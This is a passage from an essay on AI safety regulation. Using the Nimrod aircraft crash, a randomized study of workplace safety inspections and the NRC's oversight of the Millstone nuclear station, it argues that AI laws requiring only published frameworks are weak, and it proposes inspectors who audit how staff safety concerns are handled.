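Critics of such laws say that nobody can order people to care about safety, and that companies will respond to rules by producing documents. This happened with the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared its safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that it was safe to fly, had missed the hazard that destroyed it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

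Outside pressure has also worked. In a study published in 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that state safety inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones they hadn't picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the researchers found no job losses. Because the choice was random, this is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But the study covers ordinary injuries, which a factory can reduce by installing a guard on a saw, without anyone changing their beliefs about safety.

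The Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut is a harder test of enforcement because the problem there was how managers treated staff who raised safety concerns. In 1996, after such staff had faced retaliation, the NRC ordered the owner to write a plan for handling safety concerns and to pay for an independent team to oversee it. All three reactors were already shut down, and the owner needed the NRC's permission to restart them. The owner replaced senior managers and had outsiders check repeatedly whether staff felt able to speak up. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never restarted. Managers had a huge financial incentive to say the right things, so we can't be sure how much they came to believe them. Even so, an engineer with a safety concern is much better off with a manager who listens because the regulator is watching than with one who retaliates.

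The Nimrod's safety case failed because nobody seriously tested it against the aircraft. At Millstone, the overseers looked at how managers handled real complaints, and the plant stayed closed until the NRC was satisfied. The American AI laws are closer to the Nimrod approach, because they require companies to publish frameworks and follow them but don't provide for regular inspections, and the penalties are small.

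Regulators could move towards the Millstone model without trying to define a good culture. SB 53 already requires large developers to keep an anonymous channel for staff concerns and report its contents to their directors every quarter. If legislators gave an inspector access, the inspector could pick 20 concerns at random, follow each one to the decision it led to, and ask the people involved whether the record was accurate. A company could still falsify its records of how it handled concerns, but any of the staff involved might tell the inspector.
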